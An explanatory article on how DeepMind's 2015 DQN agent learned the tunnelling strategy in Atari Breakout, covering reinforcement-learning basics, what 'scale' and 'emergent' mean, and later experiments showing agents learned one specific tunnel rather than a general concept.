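# Unplanned strategies and emergent abilities in deep reinforcement learning, and what they say about general capability

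## Reinforcement learning, Breakout and what scale means

Deep reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Its developers choose the reward and the training procedure but not the resulting behaviour, which sometimes surprises them.

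The best-known case comes from Breakout, a 1970s Atari video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a bouncing ball. In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described a Google DeepMind training method in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They tested it on 49 Atari games, giving the program little more than the pixels on the screen and the score. In Breakout, the program learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed bricks from there. Nobody had programmed this strategy, and Jacobson (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games* that the research team had not thought of it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, two of the researchers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), counted it among the program's "surprisingly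 far-sighted strategies".

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told reporters that the work was a "first baby step" towards smart, general-purpose machines. But he also said, by Jacobson's account, that the program could not carry what it had learned from one situation to the next, something even toddlers can do. Both statements may well be right. To judge how much the tunnel shows about general capability, given that nobody taught the program to dig it, we need to look at what the program was doing at the time, and explaining that requires some terms.

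### Learning from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, begins with the agent and the environment. The agent is the program that observes, acts and learns from rewards. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, which here is an emulator, software that imitates the old Atari console. At each time step, the agent sees the screen and picks an action, and the emulator returns a new screen and a reward, which is a single number. In the Atari work, the reward came from the change in the game score, so the agent received a positive reward for breaking a brick and zero when the score didn't change.

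An episode is one run of this loop from start to finish, and researchers have some freedom in choosing where it ends. Mnih and colleagues ended a training episode whenever the player lost a life. Breakout takes no points away for a missed ball, so a miss reduced the agent's total reward only by preventing it from earning more in that episode.

The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, then

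return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

OpenAI gives an everyday reason for discounting ("cash now is better than cash later") and a mathematical one, which is that an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite value. Mnih and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99. The agent made about 15 decisions per second of play, so a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps, or less than five seconds. "Far-sighted" here therefore means looking seconds ahead. A delayed reward can still outweigh an immediate one if it is large enough. For example, ten bricks knocked out 100 steps from now count for about 3.7 bricks now, which is still more than one brick knocked out immediately.

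The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation, and training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. One way to do this is to use action values, also known as Q-values. An action value is the agent's estimate of the return that will follow if it takes a given action now. Once the estimates are good, the agent can simply take the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues plotted these values for Pong, a simple tennis game. While the ball was still far from the agent's paddle, every action had a value of around 0.7. As the ball came close, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have meant missing the ball and losing a point.

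An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest will never find out which others it has underrated, so training includes exploration, the deliberate trying of other actions. This agent explored crudely, by ignoring its estimates and acting at random. It did this for every choice at first and later for one in ten. According to Jacobson, Volodymyr Mnih, one of the researchers, told reporters that the agent learns by pressing keys randomly and then working out what leads to high scores, and that this fails in some games.

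In principle an agent could keep a table with one entry for every situation and action, but the table would be enormous, and an entry for one screen would not help with another that differs by a few pixels. A neural network replaces the table with a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer (or, in the 2015 agent's network, passes on zero if the sum is negative). "Deep" means that there are several layers. The 2015 agent's network took in the four most recent screens it had seen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers, and put out one action value for each available action. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the estimates better fit the rewards that arrive. Because similar screens pass through the same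 weights, what the agent learns from one of them affects its estimates for the others.

### The rules of Breakout

The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball off it. The ball also bounces off the side walls and the top boundary, and the wall of bricks sits between the paddle and the top boundary, with some open space above it. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player scores 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its colour, according to Atari's rules for the home version. The player has five balls, or "lives", and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle. The maximum score is 864 points, which the player reaches by clearing two whole walls. Researchers still use the game, and Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, a documentation page for the research version, lists only four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left.

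Breaking bricks from below is slow and risky. Atari specified in its manual for the original arcade machine that after removing one brick, the ball must touch either the paddle or the back boundary before it can remove another. Each brick taken from below therefore requires the paddle to return the ball, and the player may miss. Above the wall, the ball can bounce between the boundary and the upper bricks without the paddle, and the player cannot lose it until it drops back through a gap.

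Suppose, for illustration, that a player returns the ball 95 times out of 100. Taking ten bricks from below needs ten returns, and the chance of making all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. One good shot through a tunnel might take the same ten bricks sooner and with a single return, which the player has a 95 percent chance of making. The bricks removed to dig the tunnel score like any others. The only real drawback is having to aim at the same place repeatedly.

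The tunnel let the 2015 agent break more bricks in less time, with less risk of losing the ball. The upper bricks are also worth more points, but this could not have influenced the agent, because Mnih and colleagues capped every positive reward at 1 during training, so a 7-point brick and a 1-point brick earned the same reward.

The researchers who trained the agent didn't plan for it to tunnel through the wall, but Atari had designed the game around that strategy. Its manual defines a "breakout" as clearing an opening in the wall and then hitting the ball back through it, and tells players to expect a large number of points for doing so. The arcade machine also counters the strategy by raising the ball to its top speed when it hits a high-scoring brick and halving the paddle's width after a breakout. The Farama Foundation likewise suggests letting the ball "wreak havoc on the other side".

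### The things called scale

People often say that an ability in such agents "comes with scale". Scale covers several quantities that can change independently, and the 2015 agent is small enough that each can be given in plain numbers.

A network's size depends on its depth, the number of layers, and its width, the number of units in each layer. The Breakout network had three layers that slid small filters across the image (32, 64 and 64 filters), then a layer of 512 units, then the output layer. With four possible actions, it had about 1.7 million weights. Widening the 512-unit layer to 1,024 would nearly double that total.

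An agent can be given more experience without making its network larger, and researchers usually count that experience in environment steps. Mnih and colleagues trained for 50 million frames on each game, which they put at around 38 days of play. (The two figures agree only if the 50 million counts just the frames the agent saw, one in every four.) They compared the agent's scores with those of a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours.

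Batch size is the number of stored experiences that the training procedure averages over each time it adjusts the weights. Here it was 32. A batch of 320 would give a steadier estimate of which way to adjust the weights. It would take ten times as much arithmetic per adjustment, but the agent would not have to play any longer.

A careless reader of the 2015 results is most likely to misunderstand the number and variety of tasks. Mnih and colleagues tested their method on 49 games, from boxing to car racing, but they trained a different network on each, so the Breakout agent could not even play Pong. Kumaran and Hassabis called the result a "general purpose learning agent", which blurs the distinction between a general method and a general agent. The 2015 work produced a general method, one training procedure that works on many tasks. A general agent would be a single trained network that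 handles many tasks, including some it never trained on.

The last quantity is total compute, the amount of arithmetic in the whole training run. The layer sizes imply about 9.3 million multiplications each time the network evaluates the current screens. Over 50 million decisions, choosing moves in a single game takes about 470 trillion multiplications. Learning adds many times more, since each adjustment sends a whole batch through the network. Because compute depends on the other quantities, it is a convenient summary of them, but it doesn't show which of them changed. A network twice as large that trains for half as many steps uses roughly the same amount, and a tenfold increase could come from a larger network, more experience or a larger batch.

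### Two uses of "emergent"

Researchers use "emergent" to describe both behaviour that the designers did not plan and abilities that appear only in larger models. These are different properties, and much of the dispute over emergence comes from confusing them.

The tunnelling strategy was unplanned, but the 2015 experiment cannot show whether it appears only in larger networks, because Mnih and colleagues used one network architecture throughout. They did disable the deep network in a control experiment and found that performance suffered, but to learn whether tunnelling needs a large network, one would have to train networks of different sizes and look for the size at which it starts. An ability can also be planned and still emerge with scale, as it would if engineers trained models of several sizes to multiply three-digit numbers and only the largest succeeded.

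An unplanned strategy is a way of earning reward that the designers neither programmed nor rewarded directly. An emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would miss it. The two require different evidence. To show that a strategy was unplanned, one has to know what the designers programmed, what they rewarded and perhaps what they expected. To show that an ability depends on size, one needs measurements from models of several sizes. The tunnel in Breakout therefore doesn't by itself show that bigger models will have surprising abilities, and a graph on which performance rises smoothly with size doesn't rule out strategies that no one foresaw.

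The tunnel did depend on one kind of scale, the amount of training. In Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch recounted a demonstration that Hassabis gave at a conference in 2014. At first, the Breakout agent fumbled at random. After an hour of training it was returning the ball frequently, after two it played better than most people, and after four it had found the tunnel. Had training stopped at two hours, the agent would have been a strong player that had not found the tunnel. The agent gained more experience in the next two hours, but its network stayed the same size.

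## How the Breakout agent came to dig tunnels

Mnih and colleagues named their program the deep Q-network, or DQN. It is "model-free", meaning it learns action values directly from experience, without building an explicit simulation of the game. It therefore never predicted where the ball would go after a given shot. At each step it picked the action with the highest estimated value, or occasionally a random one. It dug the tunnel because those estimates came to favour shots at the side of the wall.

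### From screens to action values

The network takes in four screens because a single screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is heading. The same ball position can call for opposite moves, depending on its direction.

The first layer slides 32 filters, each 8 pixels square, across the screens in jumps of 4 pixels, producing a 20 by 20 grid of results for each filter. The second layer applies 64 smaller filters to those grids in the same way, and a third layer of 64 filters reduces the grids to 7 by 7. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to the ball on the left also responds to it on the right. The resulting 3,136 numbers go to the layer of 512 units and then to the outputs, one for each action. The DQN computes the values of all four Breakout actions in a single pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the screen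 and needed a separate pass for each action.

Say the agent moves left, and the emulator returns a reward r and a new screen. The agent now has better information about what moving left was worth, namely the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted value of the best action on the new screen. This sum is the target. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap, or loss, between the target and the old estimate:

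loss = (r + γ · max Q(new screen, any action) − Q(old screen, left))²

If the old estimate for moving left was 3.0, the move broke a brick (r = 1), and the best value on the new screen is 2.5, then the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 3.5. The estimate should therefore rise. If the agent loses the ball, the episode ends and the target is just the reward, which is zero.

This is circular because the target contains an estimate from the same network. Raising the value of one screen tends to raise the values of similar screens, including the next one, which raises the target too, so the estimates and targets can keep rising together. Mnih and colleagues therefore computed the targets from a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, which they updated only occasionally. Daley and Amato (2021), who rebuilt the system in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, give the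 interval as 10,000 steps. Mnih and colleagues also clipped each error to between −1 and 1 to limit how far any single error could move the weights.

The agent learns by experience replay: it stores its latest million experiences in a memory, and after every four steps it draws 32 of them at random and adjusts its weights to fit them better. If it learned from experiences in the order they happened, consecutive screens would be nearly identical. A current preference for moving left would also mean that most new experiences came from the left side of the screen, which can lock the preference in. Random draws from a large memory break up these runs of similar experiences. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, disabling replay severely worsened performance.

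The agent tries varied actions because it chooses some of them at random. Mnih and colleagues steadily lowered the share of random actions over the first 2 percent of training, then kept it at one in ten.

### From a lucky gap to a habit

An agent that just keeps the ball in play will eventually knock a hole in the wall and send the ball through it, even without aiming to. The agent then receives a burst of rewards, and how much this burst affects the action values depends on the discount factor.

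Some invented rates show how large the effect can be. From below the wall, let the agent break one brick every 40 steps, for as long as the game lasts. Above the wall, let the ball break twenty bricks at a rate of one every 5 steps, and ignore whatever comes after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, and the first brick counted as immediate in both cases:

from below: 1 + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁸⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.669) ≈ 3.0

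from above: 1 + 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + … + 0.99⁹⁵ = (1 − 0.366) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 12.9

So twenty bricks in quick succession are worth more than four times as much as an endless slow supply. Each brick counts as 1 in these sums because of the cap on rewards. The cap also means that the tunnel could help the agent only through speed and safety.

At these rates, speed matters far more than safety. If the agent has a 5 percent chance of missing each return, the value of playing from below drops only from 3.0 to 2.7. Without discounting, a brick would be worth the same whenever it was hit, and the tunnel's main advantage would be that the agent can't lose the ball while it is above the bricks. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) also describes the tunnel as a source of high reward while the ball is safe, and notes that discounting makes it even more attractive.

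The high value then spreads backwards through the targets. Once screens with the ball above the wall have high values, those values become part of the targets for screens where the ball is about to enter the gap. The values of these screens rise, and then so do the values of the screens before them. With the invented rates, a shot that breaks a brick and leaves the breakthrough one return away is worth 1 + 0.669 × 12.9, or about 9.7. The value is 7.5 with two returns to go, 6.0 with three and 4.3 with five, still well above the 3.0 for play with no tunnel in prospect.

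These numbers also show why the strategy is hard to learn. With five returns left, wasting one shot on the middle of the wall delays the breakthrough by 40 steps and lowers the value from 4.3 to 3.9. With one return left, the same mistake lowers the value by 2.2. The agent gets a clear signal about the last shot but only a faint one about where to start digging. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) describe the same difficulty in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*. Almost any return breaks a brick, so the direction of a shot affects only distant rewards, and a small error in the estimates is enough to make the agent choose a different shot.

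One lucky breakthrough could not have taught the agent much. The agent draws 32 stored experiences for every four new ones, so each comes up about eight times before newer ones overwrite it, and important experiences are drawn no more often than the rest. If the agent had kept its values in a table with a separate entry for every screen, each draw would have carried value back by one step at most, and the effect of one breakthrough would have reached back perhaps eight steps, or half a second of play, before the experience was overwritten. The network does better because raising the value of one screen with a nearly open gap also raises the values of similar screens, including ones the agent has never seen. The agent then steers towards such screens more often, breaks through more often, and stores more examples.

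Measurements on trained agents fit this account. Mnih and colleagues plotted the estimated value during a game of Breakout. It was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top, and passed 23 afterwards. Because the value rose before the breakthrough, the network's estimate already included the extra bricks that the ball would break there. To earn even the initial 17 at a steady rate, the agent would have to break a brick about every six steps, or less than half a second apart, which is very fast for play from below. That estimate therefore probably included bricks that the agent would later break from behind the wall, although it may simply have been too high.

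The plot covers a single game by a trained agent. Zahavy and colleagues trained their own DQN and examined 120,000 game states. Their agent dug its tunnel on the left, and the estimated value rose gradually as the agent cleared the bricks in the way, peaking when the tunnel opened. Once the agent started the tunnel, it kept digging until it finished. This persistence does not show what the agent had learned about tunnels in general, although it looks purposeful. *ToyBox* (2018) found that agents did not redirect their shots to a nearly finished tunnel elsewhere in the wall.

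### How much training the tunnel took

Press reports often say the agent discovered tunneling after 600 episodes. The figure comes from the caption to a video that accompanied the 2015 paper, with clips of the agent after 100, 200, 400 and 600 episodes. It digs a tunnel in the last clip. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, repeated the caption almost word for word. CinemaBlend's *Google's DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Taught Itself To Play Breakout* changed the figure to 600 games, which may be too high by a factor of five. If the caption counts training episodes, which ended with each lost ball, 600 episodes make only about 120 full games. The clips also don't show when the agent first dug a tunnel, which could have been well before the 600th episode.

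The four hours in Scientific American's account can't be converted into a number of episodes unless we know how long the episodes lasted and how fast the computer was. But Roderick and colleagues ran the original code on their own machine and needed about ten and a half days for the full 50 million steps. On a similar machine, four hours would be less than 2 percent of the run, so the tunnel seems to have appeared early.

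The agent learned to tunnel through more training alone, with a network of the same size, but further training did not reliably help. Roderick and colleagues report that a DQN may average over 400 points in Breakout and then, after another large batch of learning, only around 200. They explain that fitting a network to its own estimates is unstable, and that an adjustment can make the estimates more accurate overall while reversing the order of the two best actions, which makes the agent play worse. Mnih and colleagues dealt with the problem by saving the weights that had scored best in tests, so their published results describe the agent at its best, which may not be how it played at the end of training.

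### What the scores show

Mnih and colleagues gave the tunnel one sentence, in which they called it the optimal strategy. Their main claim was about breadth. The DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, and on 29 it scored more than 75 percent of what the professional tester did, on a scale where random play counts as zero:

relative score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

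In Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the agent 401.2, which gave the agent a relative score of 1,327 percent. Daley and Amato reached 373.4 with their own version of the program and Roderick and colleagues reached 339.3 with theirs, although both sets of scores varied much more from game to game.

The percentage is so high mainly because the tester scored so low. The agent averaged slightly less than the 432 points that the first of the two walls is worth. That is hard to reconcile with Kumaran and Hassabis's statement that its far-sighted strategies allowed it to achieve "the maximum attainable score". A five-minute limit on test games may have lowered its score. Zahavy and colleagues found that their agent got stuck when only a few bricks were left, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern and hitting none of them. The DQN's score also depended on where it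 started. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists an average of only 303.9 for the DQN in games that began from positions taken from human play.

The tester's score of 31.8 points makes a successful breakthrough unlikely. Yet human players had known about the tunnel since the 1970s, when Atari described it in the arcade manual. Either this tester had not heard of it or could not carry it out after two hours of practice. The trick itself is simple, and CinemaBlend remarked that people pick it up in far fewer than 600 games. Returning the ball accurately enough to benefit from it takes much longer to learn, and the agent was far better at this.

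The same method, with the same settings, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several hazards in an underground maze and reach a key before scoring any points. Breakout rewards a beginner for almost any contact between paddle and ball, so even random play produces something to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent has 18 actions, and if the first reward took ten particular choices in a row, random play would produce them about once in 3.6 trillion tries. The real game accepts many different routes, but all of them are longer than that. Until the agent reaches a reward, the targets contain no reward that could spread back to earlier screens.

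Improving the method did not immediately help. *Dueling Network Architectures*, or in full *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), lists four refinements of the DQN that scored between 345 and 419 points in Breakout and zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Five years later, *Agent57* (2020) reported scores for two much stronger agents, Agent57 itself and MuZero:

| Player | Breakout | Montezuma's Revenge |
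|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | 0 |
| Professional tester, 2015 | 31.8 | 4,367 |
| DQN, 2015 | 401.2 | 0 |
| MuZero | 864 | 0 |
| Agent57 | 790.4 | 9,352 |

Mnih and colleagues attributed their agent's failure in Montezuma's Revenge to the game's demand for planning over longer periods. Daley and Amato's agent also scored zero there, and they suspected weak exploration when it stalled in other games where rewards are similarly hard to find, including Private Eye and Venture. Later scores favour exploration as the explanation. MuZero plans ahead using a model of the game that it learns for itself, and it reached the maximum score in Breakout but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

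## Whether the agent had learned what a tunnel is

The DQN tunnelled well in Breakout, but its score does not show what it had learned. It may have learned that the ball can pass through a gap in the wall and that a gap is worth aiming at wherever it is. Or it may have learned only how to move the paddle on the screens that come up in its own games, in a way that keeps sending the ball to the same spot. Both would look the same in an ordinary game, and the difference would appear only if the game were changed.

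An agent can perform a strategy in the situations it trained on without having the concept behind it. Here, an agent counts as having the concept if it also uses the strategy in changed situations where the strategy would work just as well. For example, it would still go for the tunnel if the tunnel were somewhere else. An agent can meet this standard without understanding anything the way a person does.

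Researchers test whether the agent has learned what a tunnel is by changing the game, which they call an intervention, and watching what the agent does. The result is informative only if the tunnel remains as useful as before and the agent can still play. An agent that can no longer find the ball will fail regardless of what it has learned about walls. Several well-known experiments do not meet the second condition.

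### Evidence from saliency maps

The case for a concept rests largely on pictures. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that a network's output depends on. They blurred a small patch of the screen, ran the network again and measured how far the output moved:

saliency of a patch = ½ × ‖output for the screen − output with that patch blurred‖²

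A patch that makes no difference scores zero. Repeating this across the screen gives the map.

Their agent learned with A3C, a successor to the DQN's method. An A3C network has two outputs, an "actor" that gives the probability of choosing each action and a "critic" that estimates future return. They made a separate map for each output.

The agent went into what Greydanus and colleagues called a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, though they had expected likely tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game. In their example, the wall had little effect on the critic at first. Twenty frames later the far left of the wall was affecting it, and this continued for the next 70 frames. Once a site stood out, it kept standing out until the tunnel was finished. It looks a lot like the agent had a target, and the persistence matches what Zahavy and colleagues saw in their DQN.

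In maps from successive stages of training, the critic's map highlights the corner with the tunnel, while the actor's comes to highlight the ball and the paddle. So the maps mainly show that the estimated return depended on that part of the wall. The same would be true of any agent whose action values had risen as the tunnel neared completion, whether or not it could recognise a tunnel elsewhere.

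The same researchers found that an agent's behaviour in Pong could mislead an observer. Their agent beat the built-in opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. It seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. The map showed that while the agent lined up this shot, its output depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The ball and the opponent move deterministically in this game, so the agent could make the shot with a fixed series of moves.

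### Moving the tunnel

If a network responds to tunnels as such, the bright patch on the saliency map should move with the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this on an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They took a Breakout frame with a bright patch on the tunnel and mirrored the bricks from left to right, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways instead, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right.

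The complete mirror image is the most informative of these changes because the ball, paddle and gap keep the same positions relative to one another, so the mirrored shot would do exactly what the original did. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that people had mistaken a response to a place on the screen for a response to a tunnel.

The design of the network makes this less surprising. The agent had the same layout as the DQN. Its filters process every part of the screen in the same way, but the large layer above them has separate weights for each position in the grid it receives. What those weights encode about a gap on the left may not help with a gap on the right unless training also includes gaps there.

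Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how other researchers used such maps. They started from 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency to support claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims used the map to explain what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Their own experiment has a similar gap, because it measures saliency maps rather than play. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the displayed score. The agent then did worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, yet the saliency of the score barely changed. If behaviour can change while saliency barely does, then saliency that fails to follow a moved tunnel doesn't prove that the agent would fail to aim at it. To test that, someone has to move the tunnel and let the agent play.

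### A nearly finished tunnel anywhere in the wall

The *ToyBox* researchers had already done so in 2018. They rewrote Breakout so that they could pause the game at any point, move the ball or the bricks, and resume play, which is very hard to do with the original emulator. They trained two agents with PPO, a widely used training method, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The first averaged 407 points, about as many as the DQN, and the second averaged 777 out of a possible 864.

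The researchers then listed three things that a player who understood the game should be able to do, and ran 30 trials for each condition. In every trial the agent had one life, one wall and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

Such a player should be able to hit a single remaining brick, wherever it is. The agents' median time to do so ranged from 20 steps for some bricks to 400 for others, and the bricks that took longest formed no obvious pattern. The agent trained for longer hit many more of the bricks quickly. The researchers suspected that its aim had improved for some parts of the wall but not others. They also considered that the agents might have memorised sequences of moves, or learned to keep the ball alive without aiming at all.

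A competent player should also cope with a ball launched at any angle, and both agents did well, even at angles they may never have met in training. The longer-trained agent cleared the entire wall in at least one trial at each angle except perfectly horizontal, where the ball bounces from side to side forever because Breakout has no gravity. After a vertical launch, however, this agent sometimes kept hitting the ball straight up and down with the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress.

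To test the last requirement, which concerned tunnels, the researchers built a board for each brick in the wall, with a tunnel complete except for that brick. An agent that had learned to exploit tunnels should knock out the remaining brick quickly on every board. Instead, the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, and the agents sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. The less-trained agent favoured the right side of the screen, and the longer-trained agent favoured the centre column. The researchers wrote that the agents were "only good at making one specific tunnel".

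This is the best available evidence on the question. The tunnel was one brick away from opening, so it was as useful as a tunnel can be. The rules and graphics were unchanged, and the agents had already shown in the launch-angle test that they could play from unfamiliar positions.

Poor aim might still explain part of the result. The single-brick test showed that the agents could not reliably hit every part of the wall, and an agent that aimed for a distant gap and missed would also take a long time. But its shots should at least shift when the gap moves. These agents hit predictable spots wherever the gap was, which suggests that they had no target more than that they aimed badly.

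Why would an agent cope with new ball angles and not with new tunnels? Probably because of what its training contained. Every game throws the ball at the paddle from many directions, and a miss is costly every time. Holes in the wall, on the other hand, appear mostly where the agent puts them. An agent that always digs on the right will rarely see a half-dug tunnel on the left, so it gets little chance to learn that one is worth finishing. More experience of the same kind doesn't help much with this. With five times the training, the score nearly doubled and the agent still had a favourite spot, just a different one. (With only two agents, the difference between right and centre may be an accident of the training runs.)

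### Changed versions of Breakout

Other experiments altered the game itself. They are more famous than the tunnel test, and most of them say less about tunnels.

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested agents on altered versions of Breakout. They raised the paddle by a few pixels, put a solid wall in the middle of the screen, or made a group of bricks reappear somewhere else each time the ball hit it. An A3C agent trained on the standard game averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle and 9.6 with the middle wall. The researchers' own system averaged 41.4 and 35.2 on the same versions, against 36.3 on the standard game. It learned small rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and planned backwards from the reward.

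The comparison is uneven, though. The A3C agent had trained on 200,000 frames, a 250th of what the DQN saw. Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on the standard game, so we can't tell how much raising the paddle lowered its score. Their system also received a list of objects instead of the pixels a normal agent gets. When they gave A3C the same information, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1.

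A further test in the same work is fairer, because both systems had trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of some colours earned a point and bricks of others lost one, with the colours scattered at random. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side. An agent that had learned which colours earn points should aim at that side. Their system averaged 5.8 points, while A3C averaged 1.6 with object information and −3.8 without it. A3C showed no preference for either half. The scores varied widely from game to game, but the result resembles the one with the tunnels, in that A3C didn't aim at the part of the wall where its shots would have scored the most.

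In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) kept the rules of Breakout and changed only its appearance, for instance by adding a brick-sized rectangle or some diagonal lines to the background. An A3C agent that could score over 400 points on the original game scored at most 3 on the altered versions. Training the same network further on those versions took at least as long as training a new one from scratch.

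The researchers trained a second network to turn each altered picture back into an ordinary Breakout screen, and fed the result to the same agent without retraining it. The agent then scored between 300 and 362, compared with 302 on the original game. So it still had its playing skill, and had failed earlier because it couldn't recognize what was on the altered screens. That failure doesn't show whether it had learned what a tunnel is.

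In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022), a DeepMind study, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues found more mixed results. They used the 24 versions of Breakout that Atari put on the cartridge for human players, training a refined descendant of the DQN on each version and then testing every agent on every other version. The table below shows some of the scores for the agent trained on the standard game, before and after brief practice on the new version. The last column gives the score of an agent trained only on that version, for 20 times as long as the practice.

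| Version of Breakout | Standard agent, no practice | Standard agent, after practice | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 264.6 | 342.2 | 264.6 |
| Paddle a quarter narrower | 86.1 | 198.1 | 155.8 |
| Invisible wall | 22.0 | 70.0 | 247.0 |
| Timed, with a clock in place of the score | 116.9 | 112.0 | 71.9 |
| Ball passes through bricks | 316.5 | 385.4 | 386.3 |

Much of the standard agent's skill carried over to the modified versions of the game. On the timed version, it even beat the specialist without any practice. With the narrower paddle, it kept about a third of its score. After practice it reached 198 points, while a new agent with the same amount of practice reached only 14. This contrasts sharply with Gamrian and Goldberg's finding that further training was useless.

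The interesting failure is on the invisible wall, where bricks light up only briefly, when the ball hits one. The standard agent scored 22. The specialist did nearly as well as it would have on the visible wall, so the game is hardly any harder to learn. Memory can't explain the gap either, since both agents saw only the last four screens. The standard agent depended on seeing the bricks and couldn't play as if they were still there. But none of the 24 versions isolates the tunnel, so the matrix measures how much of the agent's overall skill transfers and can't show what it had learned about gaps.

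### Games made easier

An agent may score lower on a changed game because the new game is harder. To rule this out, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the deadly monkeys and coconuts are gone.

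To confirm that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited people online (they report both 128 and 134 participants) and gave each of them one of 15 games. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, drastically on 11 of them. They fell slightly on a bank-robbing game and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze and fatigue may have contributed.

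Each agent had trained for 200 million frames. Among the agents that learned from pixels, which included a DQN, the one whose score fell least used IMPALA, a training method that comes with a more elaborate network than the DQN's. It still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so an agent can tell roughly how high the ball is by looking at the opponent. Agents do come to rely on this. When Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent after each of its returns, the game got easier for a person, but the agents played worse. A saliency map would not have revealed this reliance, because it highlights the ball and both paddles, just as it would for an agent that was tracking the ball.

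Researchers call this shortcut learning. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper about robots, defines it as exploiting a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, so the policy fails once conditions change. The favourite tunnel fits this definition because "send the ball to the centre column" is a simpler rule than "find the most promising gap and aim there", and it produces almost as high a score in ordinary Breakout.

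### Marcus's objection and the replies

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had made this argument before most of the evidence existed. A widely shared video of the DQN carried a caption that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunnelling is the best technique. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replied that the system has no idea what a tunnel or a wall is and "has just learned specific contingencies for particular scenarios". He used a term from animal psychology, "overattribution", for crediting a creature with more understanding than its behaviour demonstrates.

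His main evidence about Breakout was Kansky and colleagues' experiment, which was rather thin support for so firm a conclusion because their A3C agent had so little training. But he seems to have been right about tunnels. The *ToyBox* results are what he would have predicted, and the agents had learned a very particular way of digging. He went too far with the "specific contingencies", since agents of this kind had learned a fairly general way of returning the ball. They return it from unfamiliar angles and keep much of their score on some of Atari's own variations.

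None of these studies tested the 2015 agent itself. The tunnel experiments used A2C and PPO, and the altered versions of Breakout used A3C and a later descendant of the DQN. Blüml and colleagues did include a DQN trained for about as long as the original, but their emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. The claim about the original agent is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the A2C agent whose saliency failed to follow the tunnel had the same network layout as the DQN, with weights tied to position in the same way.

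A more interesting reply is that these agents had no reason to generalise. They trained on one fixed game, would only ever play that game, and got no reward for being ready for a different one. *ToyBox* accepts that it is reasonable to fit an agent closely to its training environment if it will only work there, but adds that anyone who makes claims about the agent's reasoning needs a different sort of test. The reply explains why the agents failed, but they still failed. It is also weaker for tunnels than for raised paddles or coloured lines, because a nearly finished tunnel in an unusual column is a legal position in the ordinary game, and an agent that finished it would score sooner.

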